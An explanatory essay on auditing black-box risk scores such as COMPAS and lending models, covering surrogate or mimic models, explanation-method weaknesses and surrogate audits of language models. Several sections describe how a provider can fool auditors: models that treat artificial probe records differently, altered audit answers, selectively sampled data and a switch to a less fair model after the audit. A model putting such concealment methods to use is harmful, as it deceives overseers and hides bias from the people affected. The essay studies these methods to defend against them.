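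Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) replicated the attack in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, using the same datasets and ten disguised models. They compared the scores of hand-written explanations, some naming the sensitive feature and others an innocuous one. The AXE measure preferred the correct explanation in all ten cases. On COMPAS, correct explanations scored 0.96 to 0.99, and those naming an innocuous feature scored 0.73 to 0.76. Two older measures alter features and track how the output changes. The one that alters the supposedly important features failed in three cases, and the one that alters the supposedly unimportant features failed in seven. They failed because they query the model on the kind of artificial record that the disguise exploits.

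The test of AXE was easy because each model used only one feature on real records and the correct explanation was always among the candidates. AXE also gives high scores to features that predict the decision, whether or not the model uses them. If a lender's model used postcodes, and postcodes were closely correlated with race, an explanation that named race could score well.

### Why an audit without probes escapes

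Slack and colleagues cite Distill-and-Compare once, as an example of using explanations to find bias, but did not test their attack on it. There is a strong case that the attack would fail, though this is an inference. Tan and colleagues train their mimic model on scores that real people have already received, without querying the hidden model, so the hidden model's behaviour on artificial records does not affect the audit.

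If a court had used the COMPAS model disguised against LIME, its records would show a high-risk rating for every Black defendant and a low one for every other defendant. A mimic model that included race could reproduce those ratings from race alone, much as Tan's team recovered the three coefficients of the Stop-and-Frisk score. With a model disguised against SHAP, the mimic model would also learn from the changed decisions, which is appropriate because people received those decisions. AXE's results indirectly support this reasoning, since AXE also learns only from a model's decisions on real records.

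An auditor who wants this protection can't change a defendant's race and see whether the score changes. If the model answered probes the same way it scores real defendants, that test would separate the effect of race from that of prior arrests.

### Artificial records and thin data

The protection weakens if the auditor adds her own queries. Tan and colleagues note that more labelled records could improve a mimic model if the hidden model can be queried. The 3,000 extra records they tried for COMPAS didn't carry this risk because they belonged to real people who already had scores, but artificial records would. For example, a hidden model might add 2 points to the scores of real Black defendants but nothing to those of artificial ones. If the auditor trains a mimic model on equal numbers of real and artificial records, with the same racial mix in each, and the mimic model can't tell them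 apart, it will estimate the effect of race at about 1 point.

Submitting only real people's records would remove that clue, but a company could still change the answers it sends to an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that in an audit of 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of the demographic parity gap. As a safeguard, the paper proposes including queries whose answers the auditor already has from another source, such as the company's public service.

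Auditors also need to be careful with feature curves where few real people lie. Giles Hooker, one of the authors of Distill-and-Compare, later worked with Xi Xin and Fei Huang on a related weakness in partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one feature. To plot the effect of age, the auditor sets everyone's age to 20 and averages the outputs, then does the same for 21, and so on:

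$$PD(v)=\frac{f(v,r_1)+f(v,r_2)+\dots+f(v,r_n)}{n}$$

where $v$ is the chosen age and $r_i$ stands for the other features of person $i$. This gives an age of 20 to people with 40 years of driving experience, and a model can treat such impossible drivers differently from real ones.

Xin and colleagues tested this on nearly 100,000 French motor insurance records and on COMPAS. They made the plots for age and race in COMPAS look almost flat while keeping most of the original model's predictions. The manipulation did not require strong correlations between features, since the manipulated model kept 92 percent of the original predictions in simulated data where every pair of features had a correlation of only 0.3. Plotting a separate curve for each person revealed the manipulation in COMPAS, but only when the auditor drew all the curves. Xin and colleagues also suggest approximating the model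 with a generalized additive model and treating any disagreement with the plots as a reason for suspicion. Tan's mimic model is a generalized additive model, so it could serve as this check if the auditor trained it on real records.

The curves in Distill-and-Compare look similar to partial dependence plots, but they come from a model fitted only to the scores of real people, without any impossible combinations of traits. They are less reliable where there is little data. Only about 31 people in the COMPAS records are over 70, so the hidden model could score them very differently from everyone else with little effect on the mimic model's overall error. For combinations that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with 20 prior offences, the mimic model mostly adds a contribution for age to a contribution for prior offences, each learned from other people. The confidence intervals can't show how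 the hidden model would score people who are missing from the data. An auditor should therefore plot the number of real people beneath each curve, and draw no conclusions about the hidden model where that number is close to zero.

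## What can still mislead an auditor who trains the surrogate

An auditor who trains her own surrogate on real people's scores doesn't depend on the company's choice of surrogate or on its answers to artificial records. She can still misread why the scores differ between groups, and her records may not be representative of the decisions the company's model makes overall.

### Features missing from the records

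Suppose a hidden model gives every defendant 3 points, adds 2 for a history of drug use and ignores race. Half of the Black defendants and a fifth of the white defendants have such a history, so the groups' average scores are 4.0 and 3.4. If the audit data include race but not drug history, the mimic model copies the scores best by adding 0.6 points for Black defendants, and the hidden model would appear to the auditor to use race.

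When race and one missing yes-or-no feature are all that could affect the score, the mimic model's race effect is

$$r=d+w\,(q_A-q_B)$$

Here $d$ is the number of points the hidden model adds directly for belonging to group A, $w$ is the number it adds for the missing feature, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of groups A and B that have that feature. In the example, $r = 0 + 2\times(0.5-0.2) = 0.6$. The error can also hide a real race effect. If the model added 0.6 points directly for Black defendants, and the missing feature applied to 20 percent of them and 50 percent of white defendants, the two effects would cancel and the race curve would be flat.

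The mimic model reproduces the gap in average scores between racial groups, but the auditor can't tell how much of that gap comes from race itself. This is a deduction from how least-squares fitting works, not a published finding about Distill-and-Compare.

Comparing the mimic model with the outcome model removes part of the error. Suppose drug history does raise the risk of reoffending, but only enough to justify 1 point. The outcome model also lacks this feature, so it attributes the equivalent of 0.3 points to race, and the two models differ by 0.3 points. That difference reflects a real disparity, since the score exaggerates the gap in risk between the groups. But the fix is to reduce the weight on drug history, and an auditor who saw only the race curves wouldn't know that.

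The race curve for COMPAS probably has this problem, because Tan's test pointed to missing features. Researchers also dispute ProPublica's finding of racial bias. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) describes that finding as not validated, citing Rudin and colleagues and two other works, including a Northpointe report.

A recorded feature can cause the same error if the auditor models it too crudely. If risk scores fall with age and Black defendants are younger on average, a regression that treats everyone from 25 to 45 alike will attribute some of the effect of age to race. Tan's age curve can take any shape, which largely avoids this problem.

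The best remedy is to obtain the missing feature. If the auditor can't, she can use the formula to work out how strong the feature would have to be to produce the race effect. Suppose the effect is 0.6. If the share of people with the feature differed by 10 percentage points between the groups, the feature would have to shift the score by 6 points, which is implausible on a ten-point scale. If the share differed by 40 percentage points, a shift of 1.5 points would be enough. When the data include other features, she should compare the shares among people who are alike on those features.

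### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even with complete records, the curves depend on how the auditor fits the model. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared methods of fitting generalized additive models on ten datasets. On the COMPAS data, their models predicted reoffending rather than the COMPAS score, so the results apply directly to outcome models and only by analogy to mimic models.

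Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who didn't. Three of the methods scored between 74.2 and 74.5 percent on COMPAS, a difference well within the variation between runs. The one that builds its curves from decision trees showed no racial bias in the data, while the one that fits smooth curves called splines showed strong racial bias. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, but the third method showed no effect.

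The tree-based method found no race effect because it is greedy, meaning that at each step it adds a tree for whichever feature reduces the error most. Race has a modest influence here, so the method can attribute race's effect to correlated features. When Chang and colleagues made the method cycle through the features, it showed much larger effects for race and sex. Yet removing race from this version increased its prediction loss by only 0.1 percent, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from accuracy about whether the race effect should be there.

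The greedy method can also perform poorly on small groups. On Adult Income, its loss was 5 percent higher than the cycling method's overall, but 19 percent higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "Other". On COMPAS, its loss was 6 percent higher than the cycling method's for Asian defendants, but this is weak evidence because the group had only 31 people.

To find out which curves to trust, Chang and colleagues kept the real features of six datasets but generated new outcomes from additive models whose curves they knew. Methods tended to do best on data from a model of their own kind. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based methods still produced sudden jumps. On a 0-to-100 scale for worst-case recovery of the true curves, the cycling method averaged 38 and splines 35, while the best method reached 54.

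Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods after weighing accuracy, the number of features used and the ability to detect sharp changes. Tan's audit used a tree-based model from the same family as the cycling method, which is a sensible choice for an auditor who doesn't want to miss a race effect but is less reassuring about the shape of the curves. Splines could smooth away a pattern like the sudden drop at ages 18 and 19 in the COMPAS mimic model, and trees could exaggerate it, so an auditor should check it with another fitting method.

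Two models can also make identical predictions but divide them differently among the features. Suppose a score adds 2 points for young men and nothing for anyone else. An auditor can describe this as 2 points for being both young and male, and nothing for either alone. She can also describe it as 1 point for being young and 1 point for being male, with a correction of −1 for people who are only one of the two. Both descriptions give everyone the same score, but their curves for age and sex differ.

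Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) note in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that no unique additive explanation exists when features interact or when the additive components are correlated. They compared four ways of producing such explanations, including partial dependence and a version of SHAP, and found that distillation generally gave the most accurate additive copy of the black box. Decision trees and other explanations that model interactions tended to be even more accurate, but machine learning practitioners in a user study worked better with the additive ones.

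An auditor using Distill-and-Compare should apply the same rule in both models for dividing effects between single features and pairs. Otherwise, a gap between the models' curves might reflect only a difference in the rules. She should also repeat the audit with several fitting methods and give more weight to the gaps that persist.

### Records the audited party selects

A company that supplies the audit data can hide bias by leaving out certain people, without falsifying any scores. Fukuchi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a selected sample could look fair while remaining close to the biased data it came from. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues studied how much a company could manipulate a sample before statistical tests detected it. They measured fairness with the disparate impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the group approved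 less often divided by that of the group approved more often. Regulators often require a ratio of at least 0.8.

Suppose a large lender approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.67. In an honest sample of 50 people from each group, an auditor would expect about 30 and 20 approvals. If the lender submits a sample with 28 and 23 instead, the ratio rises to 0.82 and the lender passes. More than half of honest samples would be at least that far from the expected numbers, so no test could reasonably flag this one. With 500 people from each group, the lender would need about 280 and 225 approvals to pass, instead of the expected 300 and 200. Fewer than 2 percent of honest samples would be that far off.

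Lafargue and colleagues apply several tests of this kind. In some, they compare the decisions within each group in the sample with those in the full data. In others, they draw many random samples of the same size from the full data, measure how far each one departs from it, and flag the company's sample if it departs further than 95 percent of the random ones. Some manipulated samples still pass. The tests also require the full dataset, which Lafargue and colleagues assume a supervisory authority can demand. An authority with that access can compute the ratio directly, so the tests mainly help establish whether the company submitted a misleading sample.

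Selecting which defendants to include probably distorts a mimic model less than it distorts a simple count. If a hidden model adds 1 point to every Black defendant's score, those who remain in the sample still have that point, and a mimic model with all the relevant features could recover it if the sample was varied enough. This no longer holds when features are missing. A vendor could then make the effect of race look smaller by leaving out Black defendants whose unrecorded drug history raised their scores. This is an inference that nobody has tested on Distill-and-Compare.

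An organization that releases its own data can mislead an auditor by leaving out inconvenient records. In the audits by Tan and colleagues, the Chicago police and Lending Club released their own data, though there is no evidence that either did so. Northpointe could not select the COMPAS records, because they came from a sheriff's office. An auditor who relies on an organization's own release should compare its totals with an independent count, or draw her own random sample from a complete list of cases.

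### Models that change after the audit

An audit describes the model that produced the audited decisions. The company may since have replaced that model for innocent reasons; Lending Club, for example, says it updates its models periodically. A dishonest company could also wait for approval and then switch to a less fair model that produces the same outputs on every audited record.

Verma and colleagues calculated how much damage such a switch could do. If the company can change any decision outside the audit, it can increase the demographic parity gap by at least

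$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

or by zero if $B$ exceeds $N$. $B$ is the number of audited records and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. $N$ is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them, which means the refusals in the favoured group plus the approvals in the other group.

The lender from the earlier examples approved 300 of 500 applicants in group A and 200 of 500 in group B, so $N$ is $200+200=400$. If the auditor checks 100 records, the lender can increase the gap by at least $(400-100)/500=0.60$, from 0.20 to 0.80. Because the groups are equal in size, this is also the largest possible increase if the auditor checks the best possible records. An auditor who picks records at random does worse, because only about 40 percent of them will be among the 400 counted in $N$.

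| Records checked | Largest later gap, best choice of records | Largest later gap, random choice (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 375 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

However, the best choice of records gives a very misleading picture of the current gap, so Verma and colleagues also considered an auditor who must take equal numbers from both groups and estimate the gap to within a set tolerance. With 100 records and a tolerance of 0.05, the company could increase the lender's gap by 0.675.

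These figures are for a company that can reverse any unaudited decision, however arbitrary the resulting model. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the increases were smaller than the formula gives, but they never disappeared. Reversing 300 decisions in 1,000 would be obvious to anyone who counted approvals later, so the simplest remedy is to repeat the audit on new decisions.

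The auditor can also compare what the company tells her with what it tells its customers. In *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) studied regulators who query a platform through an official interface and also collect data from its website as ordinary users. In one simulation, the interface gave each video creator's total earnings, while the website showed the views and pay rate for each video. The regulator could check the total by multiplying each video's views by its pay rate and adding the results, which would expose any false answer.

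But as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove, a regulator who can check every answer this way doesn't need the interface. In most real cases she can check only some of the answers, because website data are slow to collect and may lack the necessary details. If she doesn't know how the two sources should correspond, she learns nothing from comparing them.

For risk scores, the second source could be the score sheets that courts or defendants hold. If a vendor had altered 5 percent of the scores it released, comparing 60 randomly chosen records with the original sheets would reveal at least one alteration about 95 percent of the time. Checking sheets issued after the audit would extend this protection to later decisions.

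### Surrogates for language models

The four scores Tan audited came with tables of named features. A language model that scores comments or biographies works on free text, so the auditor may need another language model as the surrogate. She can't read that surrogate's workings as curves, but she can still use it to estimate the size of a disparity.

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) tested how many queries this takes. They trained HateBERT, a small language model for detecting abusive language, on deliberately corrupted labels to make it worse at recognising toxic comments about Black people. The true disparity, measured as the difference in ranking accuracy between groups, was about 0.14. Chang's team used the same kind of measure.

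The surrogate's estimate of the disparity matched the true one only after about 500 to 750 queries. Before that, the estimate often had the right direction but badly the wrong size, even as the surrogate's scores came to resemble HateBERT's. The threshold comes from one small classifier, so it may not hold for larger models.

Hartmann and colleagues therefore don't rely on a single surrogate. Their method looks for two surrogates that fit the answers so far, one with the largest possible disparity and one with the smallest. It then queries the comments on which the two disagree most, which narrows the range of possible disparities. This resembles a search of the Rashomon set, but with new queries to rule out candidates. To estimate the disparity to within 0.02, the method needed 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for a sample balanced by group and label. For a margin of 0.05, which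 would be enough to detect a disparity of 0.14, the numbers were 80 and 452.

Hartmann and colleagues also audited GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on guessing people's occupations from their biographies. The method needed 340 queries to reach a margin of 0.02, compared with 1,748 for the balanced sample. But it was less accurate than simple sampling for roughly the first 100 queries, and the true disparity fell outside its range more often than with HateBERT. They attribute this to the mismatch between the surrogate and the much larger GPT-4.1-mini, and caution against treating the range as a guarantee.

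### Replacing the black box

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. In their paper on additive explanations, Tan and colleagues summarise the underlying concern as being that explanations added afterwards can be unreliable or misleading. If a court used an additive model, its curves would be the actual scoring rule, so nobody would need to ask how faithfully a surrogate copied it.

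A readable model would also help with problems that a surrogate audit doesn't address. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* lists possible violations of defendants' due process rights and the difficulty of checking that a score used the correct inputs. A defendant who knew the formula could recalculate his score and find a wrongly entered conviction, which he couldn't do with a mimic model whose average error is 2 points.

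There is only weak evidence that readable models are less accurate on the kind of data discussed here. Across the ten datasets that Chang and colleagues used, the best additive models averaged 86.6 percent ranking accuracy, the same as a boosted-tree model that could use interactions. On COMPAS, the additive models did as well as the boosted trees and much better than a random forest. There were exceptions, such as one set of intensive care records, where a random forest reached 86.0 percent and the best additive model reached 83.5 percent.

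Rudin's proposal is the better option for an agency choosing a model, but it doesn't help a journalist or researcher who has no say in that choice. ProPublica and Tan's team could not make Broward County replace COMPAS, but they could examine the scores it had already given thousands of people. An agency that can demand access or change its supplier could then investigate the differences they found.
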